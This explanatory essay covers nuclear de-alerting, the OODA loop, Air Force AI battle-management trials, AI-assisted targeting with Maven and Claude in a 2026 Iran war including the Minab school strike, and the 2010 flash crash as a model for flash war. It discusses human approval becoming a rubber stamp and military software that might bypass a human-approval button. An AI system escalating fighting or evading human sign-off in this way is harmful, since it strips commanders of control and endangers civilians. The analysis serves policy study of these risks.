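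The reply is also less convincing for Russia. In 1997 Russia usually had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol and one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles in the field. Under the de-alerting plan, 128 to 400 warheads would have stayed hidden at sea, and another 9 to 18 on land. Those warheads could still have destroyed many American cities, but a Russian planner had to worry that American forces might find both submarines. The plan therefore began by reducing the American weapons that threatened Russia.

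Eurasia Review's *US Asked To Abandon Cold War Nuke Strategy* quotes a bolder claim that Global Zero made in 2012: de-alerting would make nuclear forces more likely to survive because it would lengthen warning time. That would be true if both sides de-alerted and each could see the other preparing to attack, but not if one side could secretly put its missiles back on alert.

### The race back to alert

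The best-known objection to de-alerting also rests on secret preparation. In a crisis, each government might rush to make its missiles ready before the other did. Suppose both sides need 24 hours and one starts six hours before the other notices and follows. The first side would then have six hours in which its missiles were ready to fire and its opponent's land-based missiles were not. De-alerting could therefore damage crisis stability, a condition in which neither side gains by striking first or hurrying.

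Cartwright and Vladimir Dvorkin, a retired Russian general, answered that without launch on warning, neither side would need to put its missiles back on alert. They thought both countries had forces that could survive a first strike, so there would be no race to re-alert (Common Dreams, 2015). Wright made the same argument.

This is a good answer if leaders would ignore their silo missiles during a crisis. But a president might want them ready for another reason, such as to signal resolve, and the other side could not be sure of the motive. The six-hour lead would still matter much less if the slower side had submarines that the faster side could not find.

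*De-alerting Strategic Forces*, a chapter in a Hoover Press book, answers the objection by arguing that existing forces are already prone to "break-neck re-alerting" in a crisis. American crews would have to load nuclear weapons onto bombers, and Russia would want to send submarines out of port and missile trucks out of their garages. That is a fair point about those forces, but silo missiles are already on alert, so they would add nothing to such a race today. A de-alerting plan would have to avoid creating a new race to re-alert them, for example by disabling the silos in a way that takes weeks to reverse.

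### Verification and the "hair trigger"

Inspectors could check missile silos, but submarines are harder to inspect because they need to stay hidden. Blair and colleagues admitted that neither country could determine the status of the other's submarines at sea without elaborate arrangements. They proposed relying on inspections for land-based missiles and developing better methods for submarines later. Cheating would matter most if it allowed a disarming first strike. A few missiles kept secretly on alert could not achieve that against a country with submarines at sea, though a large hidden force might.

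Officials and other defenders of the current posture also reject the term "hair trigger". A gun with a hair trigger fires at a light touch, but a nuclear launch requires a presidential order and crews to check it. Deaile and Mauroni accused the Global Zero commission of "hyperbole and misinformation". The Pentagon prefers terms such as "day-to-day alert" and "prompt-launch status", according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016).

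The officials are right that the missiles will not go off by themselves, but the safeguards they cite mainly prevent accidental or unauthorised launches and do not give anyone longer to judge a warning. The Union of Concerned Scientists wrote that officers have only three or four minutes to decide whether a warning is genuine, and its complaint would be the same whatever the Pentagon called the alert status.

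### Why the proposals failed

Obama came closest to taking missiles off hair-trigger alert. He promised to do so as a candidate and again early in his presidency, but his 2010 review of nuclear policy kept them on alert. Wright presumed that Obama had accepted the Pentagon's advice. Officials said they did not want to take options away from a president. Wright answered that arms control often works by removing dangerous options, as when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1987 to eliminate a class of shorter-range missiles.

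The political timing was poor as well. The 1997 plan was meant to speed up cuts under START II and START III, but START II never took effect and the two countries never concluded START III. Cartwright's commission reported in 2015, a year after Russia seized Crimea. Worse relations made a false alarm more dangerous, but they also made a surprise attack seem more plausible to the people who feared one. Deaile and Mauroni suspected that the commission's real aim was total nuclear disarmament, which Global Zero openly supported.

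Von Hippel wrote that political leaders had forgotten to stand down their forces in the euphoria after the Cold War, and that both militaries were convinced nothing could go seriously wrong. He expected no change until the public demanded it. Inattention explains why missiles stayed on alert in the 1990s better than it explains Obama's decision, since Obama had considered the question and his administration chose to keep them ready.

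New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired on 5 February 2026. Kimball had warned in 2019 that without it the two largest arsenals would have no binding, verifiable limits for the first time since 1972. Later that month the physicians' group IPPNW, in its *Recommendations to the 2026 Review Conference* (2026), said the danger of nuclear war was greater than at the height of the Cold War and urged governments to act at that year's Non-Proliferation Treaty conference.

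By then neither country had adopted the main proposals, and the end of New START made some of them harder to carry out. Blair and colleagues had planned to verify de-alerting with START I inspections. New START later provided its own inspections, but these stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023. Either president could still give up launch on warning, or pin the safety switches open as Bush did in 1991, without a treaty. But China is moving towards launch on warning, so an agreement between Washington and Moscow would no longer cover every large nuclear force with that option.

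## Why do armed forces want to decide faster than their enemies?

De-alerting would give leaders more time by slowing nuclear forces down. In conventional war, American planners have spent decades trying to speed up decisions because they expect the slower side to lose. They usually trace this idea to John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, who described a decision as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, known as the OODA loop.

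### Boyd's loop

Boyd wrote very little and spread his ideas through long briefings. Air University, the Air Force's college, published his slides after his death as *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*. The slides begin with air combat, where Boyd wanted a fighter that could gain and lose energy quickly while out-turning its opponent, so that its pilot could make an attacker overshoot or stay behind a defender. He drew from this a general rule that, to win, a side should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's loop.

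Observing means taking in information, including the results of one's own earlier actions. Orienting means making sense of that information, using a picture of the world that comes from culture, experience and events so far. Deciding means choosing what to do, and acting means doing it. People's orientation also affects what they look for and which options they consider, and what they learn from acting changes their orientation the next time.

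Suppose a pilot sees an enemy turn left and begins a turn to cut him off. If the enemy has already reversed direction, the pilot is responding to a situation that no longer exists. If this keeps happening, the pilot's understanding of the fight becomes less and less accurate. Boyd thought that whole armies could fall behind events in the same way, and gave the German campaign of 1940 as an example. He wanted to shorten his own side's decision time and lengthen the enemy's, partly by hiding and distorting what the enemy could observe. His goal was to confuse the enemy so much that it would "over and under react".

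Deciding faster than an enemy can confuse it into overreacting. This may help win a battle, but it is dangerous in a nuclear crisis, because a confused government with missiles ready to fire may launch them.

### What "faster wins" leaves out

Frans Osinga, a Dutch military scholar, wrote the introduction to Ian Brown's *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (2025), a collection of transcripts of Boyd's talks. He explains that most people know the loop as a simple circle of four steps and take it to mean that whoever goes round faster wins, but that Boyd never drew this circle. This version entered American defence policy in 1996, when the Joint Chiefs of Staff promised that US forces would achieve "OODA-loop dominance". General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003, also spoke of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle.

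The popular version has some basis, since Boyd often recommended speed, but his slides call orientation the most important part of the loop. *Not So Fast! Boyd OODA Looping Is More Than Speed* (TaoSecurity, 2015), a post on a computer-security blog, collects passages on this point from an earlier book by Osinga. Osinga argued that someone who reacts very fast but is constantly surprised has learned nothing about the opponent, and that relative tempo and changes of rhythm mattered more than absolute speed. Raska (2025) likewise writes in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making* that for Boyd the real advantage lay in disrupting an adversary's orientation.

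A faster loop can do harm if the orientation is wrong. Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*, an essay on a website about Boyd's ideas, uses the term "incestuous amplification" for cases where orientation distorts what people observe. In November 1956, for example, officers linked a flock of swans over Turkey to a supposed Soviet offensive, and working faster would only have brought them to the wrong conclusion sooner. JAPCC's *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, an article from a NATO-accredited air power centre, makes a similar point about compromised intelligence. It also expresses doubt that a model of a duel still works for a large command whose members decide at different speeds.

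After failures such as the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran in 1980, Boyd complained that the military's answer was more sensors and computers, all tied into "one giant, fully informed, fully capable" command system, an approach that armed forces later adopted. He preferred to rely on people who had trained together and trusted one another, because they could act on a commander's intent with few explicit orders.

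Boyd's evidence was thin. Osinga cites critics who complain that Boyd relied on secondary histories, borrowed ideas from physics by analogy and never tested the loop as a hypothesis. One of them, J. P. Storr, argued that real headquarters do not have OODA loops, because they work on many decisions at once. Osinga thinks most critics underrate Boyd but agrees that the work has obvious flaws. The case for speed is most convincing in a duel like the one Boyd started from, where each opponent responds directly to the other.

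### From faster staffs to hyperwar

Robert Work, deputy defense secretary from 2014 to 2017, asked how the United States should respond if its rivals let machines make decisions faster but worse than people would. His question assumes that speed can sometimes make up for poor judgment.

John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, went further in their 2017 article "On Hyperwar". According to American Security Project, a Washington research group, they defined hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the OODA loop, so that the time between observing and acting nearly disappears. C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI fueled machine waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the vivid scenes of autonomous weapon swarms they used to present the idea. These scenes illustrate what hyperwar might look like, but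 they are not evidence that the side with fewer human decisions would win. Husain also had a commercial interest in military AI. U.S. Naval Institute's *AI Will Change the Balance of Power*, published later in the same magazine as "On Hyperwar", predicted that AI would upset the usual ways of calculating military strength and urged the United States to invest more in research.

According to Foreign Policy's *A Million Mistakes a Second* (2018), Chinese military academics have also speculated about a "battlefield singularity", the point at which combat moves too fast for human decision-making. This gives American planners a reason to wonder whether Chinese commanders intend to give up control, though it does not show that they do.

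The Pentagon's main plan for faster decisions is Joint All-Domain Command and Control (JADC2), which is meant to connect sensors and forces across all the services. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises the plan's 2022 strategy, which has three pillars, "sense, make sense, and act". AI has its largest role in the second, making sense of the data, which is orientation in Boyd's terms.

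The fourth of the strategy's five lines of effort is to integrate nuclear command, control and communications into JADC2. Closer links between conventional and nuclear networks could let an error in one spread to the other, even though the integration does not put AI in charge of a launch. Bracken worried about this kind of coupling.

Some scholars see Boyd's influence in these plans. Brian Price, in *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption* (2023), observes that Boyd's description of many simultaneous attacks could also apply to joint all-domain operations. But a network joining every sensor and force looks a lot like the giant command system Boyd complained about, though the resemblance depends largely on whether junior commanders use it to act for themselves or senior commanders use it to direct them.

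In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (2022), James Johnson objects to automating orientation at all. He argues that machine-learning predictions get worse where data are sparse, as they are for nuclear war, or where an enemy has manipulated the data. He also thinks that confining AI to tactical decisions would do little to contain its strategic effects, because a small action can have large political consequences. Raska adds that commanders may face a new "digital fog of war" when several AI systems of varying reliability interpret the same events.

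In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, issued an AI strategy that treats military AI as a race and moving too slowly as a greater risk than deploying imperfectly aligned systems.

### What the Air Force's trials measured

In 2025 the US Air Force ran three trials in Las Vegas to test whether AI could speed up battle management, the work of directing aircraft and weapons during a fight. It called them Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Software teams, mostly from private companies, built tools in a week or two, and the Air Force compared their results in simulated combat with those of people working unaided.

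| Trial | Task | People alone | With AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, announced in June | Work out which actions are possible and permitted against a target | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster; machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, July | Match weapons to targets | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds, not all of them viable |
| DASH 3, September | Write courses of action for problems involving several services | About 19 minutes; 48% of plans viable | Under 1 minute; 97% viable for the best tool |

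The DASH 1 figures come from an Air Force release reprinted in MilitarySpot's *Air Force Pioneers Human-Machine Teaming* (2025). The crews worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it, so some of the improvement may have come from practice.

Accounts of DASH 2 differ on accuracy. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) put the software on par with people. But Major General Robert Claude told reporters that the AI plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", according to Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather. Both accounts could be true, since people make mistakes too. But a subtle mistake takes an expert some time to find, and the tools produced plans much faster than any expert could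 check them. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. A person who wanted to check them all in the same time would have had:

*3,600 seconds ÷ 6,000 solutions = 0.6 seconds per solution*

Someone, or more likely the software, has to choose which few solutions the officer considers. For at least one tool, only 70% of the recommendations were valid, though the Department of War thought a single adjustment would have raised this above 90%.

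The DASH 3 result is more impressive because the best tool was more accurate as well as faster. According to the Air Force's account in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, officers from the United States, Canada and Britain worked on problems such as moving aircraft to new bases and dealing with electronic warfare. The organisers observed no hallucinations (false or irrelevant AI output), although TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* had reported some in earlier Air Force testing.

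Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the trial, listed several limits in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately put the officers under stress and gave them problems outside their normal training. People and machines received about 20 pages of briefing material, but the company behind the best tool had reformatted all of it for its software. The trial used unclassified approximations of real data and covered only one of the 13 steps in producing a plan that forces can carry out. None of the tools was ready for operational use.

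Comparing the best tool with typical human performance also favors the machines. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team. Weather was another gap. Henley writes that people added its effects by hand, although weather was the source of the kind of error Claude had described.

Even so, DASH 3 is evidence against the broadest version of Johnson's argument, that AI cannot reliably help commanders understand unfamiliar situations. The best tool handled problems that were new to it and to the officers. The exercise doesn't weaken his narrower argument about sparse or manipulated data, because the organisers had checked the data beforehand. A test of Boyd's theory would need an enemy trying to mislead the machine.

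A trial in May 2026 joined three AI functions into one process. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager quoted in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking. With the tool, the team could complete five or six in about the same time, or roughly 10 minutes each.

The team could instead have completed one tasking quickly and spent the rest of the hour checking it. AI can therefore give commanders more time to decide, but they choose whether to use it for judgment or for more attacks. Commanders faced that choice in the 2026 Iran war. Ohlund told DefenseScoop that early results showed a significant acceleration, though analysis was still under way. *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the Air Force held another trial later in the year and intends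 to move successful tools onto classified networks for operational use.

### The speed race as a game

Two rivals can face pressure to automate even if neither thinks machines make better decisions. Suppose the rivals, A and B, each choose between leaving decisions to people and automating those decisions. The numbers below are illustrative, and a higher number is better for the side that gets it.

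| | B keeps people deciding | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people deciding** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A automates** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B leaves decisions to people, A gets 4 by automating and 3 by not automating. If B automates, A gets 2 by automating too and only 1 by staying slow. So whatever B does, A does better by automating, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore automate and get 2, although both would have got 3 if neither had automated. Neither is then faster than the other, and both have less control, including over fighting that their machines might start or escalate. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

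Both sides would be better off with an agreement to keep people making the decisions, but each would have to trust the other to honor it. Fujimoto and Benz explain that such trust is difficult because compliance is hard to verify. Inspectors enforcing a 1987 missile treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same, but no comparable physical measurement exists for AI. An inspector might confirm that a command post has a button for human approval without learning whether its software can bypass the button in wartime.

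### When speed stops paying

The result of the game depends on its payoffs, which machine errors can change. Suppose a side that automates loses another 2 points to errors by its own machines. If B keeps people deciding, A now gets 2 by automating and 3 by keeping people deciding too. If B automates, A gets 0 by automating and 1 by keeping people deciding.

*4 − 2 = 2, which is less than 3*

*2 − 2 = 0, which is less than 1*

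Each side would now do better to keep people deciding, whatever the other did. With these payoffs, any error penalty above 1 point has the same effect. The answer to Work's question therefore depends on how much worse the rival's machines are and how serious their mistakes are. A military might accept a wasted missile in exchange for speed, but probably not an attack on the wrong country's forces.

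Physical limits matter too. Suppose that planning an air strike takes 19 minutes, as in DASH 3, and the aircraft need an hour to reach the target. Cutting the planning to one minute shortens the whole operation from 79 minutes to 61:

*(79 − 61) ÷ 79 = 23%*

Planning has become 19 times faster, but the attack arrives less than a quarter sooner. The supply of weapons can also limit the pace. A force with 50 missiles cannot carry out 6,000 plans, though it may benefit from having more plans to choose from. Critics cited by Osinga say speed matters relatively little in long civil wars and insurgencies.

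In nuclear war, deciding quickly has some value for a president who fears losing silo missiles, but almost none for one who can rely on hidden submarines. A computer that assessed the warning five minutes sooner would help most if the president used the extra time to check whether the attack was real.

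## How did AI change the pace of targeting in the 2026 Iran war?

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They planned the strikes with the Maven Smart System, software that combines intelligence from many sources and recommends what to hit and with which weapon. The system, built by Palantir, grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon started in 2017 to search drone footage for militant hideouts.

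### From intelligence to strike

*AI in Iran*, a defence analyst's article for Forecast International, describes how American staffs traditionally prepare an air campaign. Intelligence officers use satellite images, intercepted signals and other sources to build a database of thousands of possible targets, with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A weaponeer matches each target with a weapon. A lawyer advises the commander on the consequences of a strike, but the commander decides. Planners then turn the database into a war plan, and operations staff divide it into orders for up to two days ahead.

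Maven puts much of this work into one program. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March that commanders had previously needed eight or nine systems (Klare 2026, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*). Stanley was speaking at Palantir's own conference, but other accounts describe the system in much the same way. The table combines his description with accounts from Vision of Humanity, a website run by the Institute for Economics and Peace, and from The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic's Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war*.

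| Step | What Maven reportedly does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find a target | Combines radar signals, images and communications and marks possible targets | Supply and update the intelligence |
| Confirm it | Classifies the object and gives a confidence score | Formally identify it as a target |
| Choose a weapon | Recommends a weapon, a unit and a plan of attack | Choose among the options |
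| Review the law | Evaluates the legal grounds for a strike | Advise the commander |
| Approve the strike | Presents the options on an officer's screen | Authorise the strike or refer it to someone senior |

AI most visibly sped up finding targets and choosing weapons, where staff used to move information between systems. Confirming targets is harder to speed up safely. A confidence score applies to a model's recognition of an object, but a model can correctly recognise a building without establishing who uses it now.

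In the US military's 2024 tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with about 84% for human analysts, according to Tech Brew's *The automated war machine goes into hyperdrive*. The software may have improved a good deal by 2026.

### What the language model did

Maven also contains Claude, Anthropic's large language model, which the Pentagon had decided to phase out after a dispute over its military use. Klare dates the merger of Maven and Claude to late 2024. Commanders can use the combined system to list targets by type, such as missile batteries or senior officers, and rank them by importance. After an attack, it can review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. The Decoder, citing the Washington Post, reports that the system suggested hundreds of targets in Iran and gave precise coordinates.

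These descriptions cover Maven as a whole, so they do not show that Claude chose the targets. Vision of Humanity describes a smaller role for Claude, Putting intelligence reports into plain language for officers. Forecast International says Claude coordinates other parts of the software but neither detects objects in images nor directly recommends targets. Programs that combine data and estimate damage also predate language models. Forecast International acknowledges that parts of its account are speculative, but the account gives good reason to doubt headlines that credit Claude with the whole campaign. Maven could presumably run without Claude if its operators did more steps by hand.

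### A thousand decisions an hour

The first-day figure of 1,000 targets comes from US Central Command, which ran the American campaign. Reports of about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours could also be accurate, because several strikes can hit one target. On 8 April the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in 38 days.

*1,000 targets ÷ 24 hours = about 42 an hour on the first day*

*13,000 targets ÷ 38 days = about 342 a day on average*

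The first day was about three times as busy as the average day. Staff may have prepared many of the targets before the war, which would explain the difference, so the total is poor evidence of how quickly anyone could find and check a new one. O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that by July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted.

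A third figure is a goal of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. Vision of Humanity links this goal to Scarlet Dragon, a live exercise that has tested Maven since 2020. In the exercise, 20 soldiers handled a targeting workload that had taken about 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

*3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 decisions = 3.6 seconds per decision*

This is the average interval between decisions across the whole force, not the time a person spends on each one. A supermarket with 50 tills also serves a customer every 3.6 seconds if each customer takes three minutes. The time available for a decision depends on how many people are working in parallel and how many of them each decision needs:

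*time per decision = 3.6 seconds × people deciding ÷ people needed for each decision*

Twenty people working separately would have 72 seconds for each decision, and 1,000 people would have an hour. If 100 people shared the work and each decision needed four of them, they would have 90 seconds. Preparation also matters, because an officer who releases a strike in ten seconds may be relying on hours of checking that colleagues did months earlier, or on no checking at all. More than 20,000 military personnel were using Maven by May 2025, according to The Decoder, but that figure does not show how many approved targets in Iran.

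Vision of Humanity infers that American forces reached the goal from Cooper's remark that processes which used to take hours or days now took seconds. But the remark describes how long a process took, so it does not establish how many decisions officers made an hour. At the full rate, they would have made 24,000 decisions on the first day, or 24 for every target struck, which is possible if small choices count as tactical decisions.

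The staffing figure from the exercise is more worrying than the 3.6 seconds. If 20 people do the work of 2,000 in the same time, each target gets a hundredth of the human attention, so ten hours of staff time become six minutes. Much of the lost time may have been spent copying data between systems, which is no loss, but some was probably spent checking. Tech Brew applies the exercise's ratio to the Iran war, where the real staffing may have been different.

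### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. United Nations investigators counted 157 dead, 123 of them children (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*). Other counts range from 156 to about 175.

The school building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Forecast International, citing the New York Times, writes that a fence was built between the two sometime between 2013 and 2016, but that the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still showed the building as part of the base. By 2026 the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. Amnesty International found that guided weapons had directly hit the school and 12 structures in the base. These direct hits fit a deliberate strike based on old data better than a stray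 missile.

The US government has been slow to explain the school strike. The New York Times reported in March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Shalev writes that Cooper conceded in May that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. But in June President Donald Trump said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not think the United States was to blame, according to the Associated Press story *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (95.5 WSB, 2026). CNN then reported that the military had delayed its intelligence review of the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. As of 26 November, the Pentagon had not released its findings.

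The UN mission published its own findings on 17 September. It had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed war crimes in Minab and in a second strike on a sports facility, according to AsiaOne's *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission called the Minab strike an indiscriminate attack caused by a reckless failure to verify the target, according to Rona's *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran* (2026), though Rona thought it could have made a more convincing case. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejected the mission's legal reasoning, but it too described both attacks as American airstrikes.

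### Did AI or haste contribute?

The published evidence does not settle whether AI contributed to the strike on the school. Klare reports a preliminary assessment by Central Command that the school was on an AI-generated target list and that human supervision had been inadequate. But he also calls AI's role unclear and quotes officials who told the New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. They blamed "human error in wartime". By November, O'Connor could point to media reports that attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The reports cited officials, but the inquiry that could confirm them was still secret.

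The original mistake was in the intelligence data, and an analyst working by hand from the same data could have made it too. If Maven did put the school on a list, it would have passed on an error that people failed to catch, which is a serious failure but a different one from a machine mistaking a school for a barracks.

The evidence about haste is weaker. Forecast International argues that Central Command produced targets too fast to verify them, but describes the failure to validate the data as somewhat speculative. It does not report how long officers spent on this target. The UN mission found that verification was reckless, but this does not establish that officers were short of time. The data had been wrong for about ten years, so a rush on 28 February cannot be the whole explanation.

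During the NORAD false alarms, officers caught the errors by comparing their displays with independent sensors. Independent evidence about the school was also available in recent satellite images and on the internet. Software could flag when such sources contradict the target database, but Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for such features. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody checked, and AI that copies existing procedures can speed up such errors.

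Shabibi (2026) investigated Maven's earlier use in *Maven's dawn*, written for the monitoring group Airwars, and found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia. Harm increased when the technology arrived, but the timing alone does not prove that the technology caused the increase.

### People in charge, or a rubber stamp?

American commanders say AI assists people, who still make the decisions. Cooper said in March that it helped leaders sort through data and make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react". Forecast International writes that people selected every target, in line with Pentagon policy. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision on the Minab strike, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). This was his own assessment,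 not a finding of the inquiry.

Critics mostly accept that a person approved each strike but doubt that the approval meant much. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British research institute, warned that approval could become "a mere formality" if people trusted the machine. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had very little time to review each target. David Leslie, a professor of ethics and technology, worried that people might feel detached from a strike when they had left the thinking to a machine. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses told a congressional hearing that human approval might not be enough for control.

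Both sides could be right, since an officer can approve every strike without having time to judge any of them. To decide between the two sides, an outsider would need to know how long reviewers spent on each target and how many of Maven's recommendations they rejected.

The Decoder uses "decision compression" to mean the shortening of strike planning from days or weeks to minutes or seconds. The phrase is somewhat confusing because planning includes much more than a commander's judgment. Faster planning does not necessarily leave the commander less time to judge.

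Craig Jones, a lecturer at Newcastle University who studies how militaries find and strike targets, thinks the risks grow with the speed. He told Angelo (2026), in *Trump’s strike on Iran and the new breed of AI wars*, that going from gathering intelligence to bombing could take as long as six months in the Second World War and in Vietnam. He also said that AI multiplies errors by orders of magnitude, which is an argument, not a measurement. He acknowledged that people make grave intelligence errors without AI, as they did before the invasion of Iraq.

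### Twenty seconds in Gaza

According to reports on Israel's war in Gaza, the Israeli army used a system called the Gospel to select buildings and another called Lavender to identify people as suspected militants. Lavender's database at one point contained 37,000 potential targets. A former Israeli chief of staff said one AI system could generate about 100 targets a day, up from about 50 a year before the system was introduced, according to Tech Brew.

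The Israeli publications +972 and Local Call interviewed six intelligence officers, and Vision of Humanity summarises their testimony. One officer who used Lavender spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He said he had "zero value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Reviewers used the time only to check that the person was male.

Reviewing 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each would take 20 minutes. Unless the officer had a lot of other work, he could have spent longer on each one. The short reviews therefore look more like a choice about how much checking was enough than the result of a deadline.

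Comparing these 20 seconds with the 3.6 seconds of the American goal does not show that reviews in Iran were shorter, because several people can make decisions at the same time. Six people who each spent 20 seconds on a decision could make 1,080 decisions an hour. The 20-second figure from Gaza also comes from one anonymous officer, who was describing reviews of individual people, whereas the school in Minab was a building.

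### Chosen speed and forced haste

A president who receives a missile warning has a deadline because the enemy's warheads may already be on their way. The United States had no such deadline when it opened the war with Iran. It chose the day and could have delayed any strike that needed more checking, and a targeted building would still have been there a week later.

The cruiser USS Vincennes was in a different position in 1988, when it shot down an Iranian airliner in the Persian Gulf and killed 290 people. According to O'Connor, investigations blamed human error by an overwhelmed crew within range of enemy aircraft. If the crew had waited and the aircraft had been hostile, their ship might have been hit. They made their mistake without AI, and a tool that identified the aircraft sooner might have given them more time to think.

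The distinction is less clear once a war has started. Delaying part of an opening attack can lose the element of surprise and give the defenders time to recover, and mobile missile launchers may move or fire before a slow review ends. These are good reasons to hurry some strikes, but they do not apply equally to every building on a list of 1,000.

The fast start did not bring a quick victory. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein thought that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with military success. The war weakens the case for accepting shorter reviews in exchange for a faster win, though it does not show that a slower campaign would have done better.

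## What is a flash war, and could one happen?

In a flash war, automated systems would start or escalate the fighting by reacting to one another before people could intervene. The United States could have slowed its strikes on Iran to check more of its targets, but commanders in a flash war would not have that choice. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies' shares, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016) explains that the index recovered almost all of the loss in the next 15 minutes and that no news could account for the movement.

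### The crash of 6 May 2010

Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published their reconstruction that September. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, investors were already worried about European government debt and many buyers were holding back. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, futures contracts tied to the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion in total. Its program kept sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

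Fast automated traders bought some of these contracts, then started selling them at 2:41. They also traded heavily with one another, which raised the volume without bringing in more long-term buyers. The fund's program sold faster as volume rose. If 10,000 contracts changed hands in one minute, its target for the next minute would be 900. If traders passed the same contracts back and forth until the volume doubled, the target would rise to 1,800.

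In the roughly 15 seconds before the market hit bottom, the fast traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings. Orders to buy E-minis had shrunk from $6 billion that morning to $58 million. Duffy (2010), testifying to a Senate committee for the exchange operator CME Group, said the price then fell 12.75 points, about 1%, in half a second.

At 2:45:28 the exchange's computers automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and began to rise. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) calculated in *The Flash Crash* that E-minis fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and then rose 6.4% in the next 23.

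Trading in individual shares took longer to settle. Some firms' programs shut down automatically, and their staff had to work out whether the prices were real or came from faulty data, as NORAD's officers had to do with their missile counts. Some firms stopped bidding altogether. A few shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Afterwards the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at prices at least 60% above or below those at 2:40.

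The trigger is still disputed. CME Group (2010) objected that the fund made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes, and that it sold more than half of its contracts while the market was rising. CME was defending its own exchange, but its claim about timing fits the regulators' account, in which the fund had sold only about 35,000 contracts by 2:45. Kirilenko and colleagues found that fast traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by taking the last offers at each price before slower traders could.

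In 2015 the US government accused Navinder Sarao, a trader in Britain, of placing large orders that he never meant to complete. Regulators alleged that these orders contributed directly to the crash, according to Nautilus. But Aldrich and colleagues thought it "highly unlikely" that his orders could have caused it, Fortune (2016) reported. They blamed market conditions and the way the fund sold its contracts, according to FindKnowDo's *Academics Deconstruct the Flash Crash of 2010*. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a paper also called *The Flash Crash*, pointed to a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices equal across exchanges. The shares whose prices first drifted apart between exchanges were the first to crash, according to INSEAD Knowledge.

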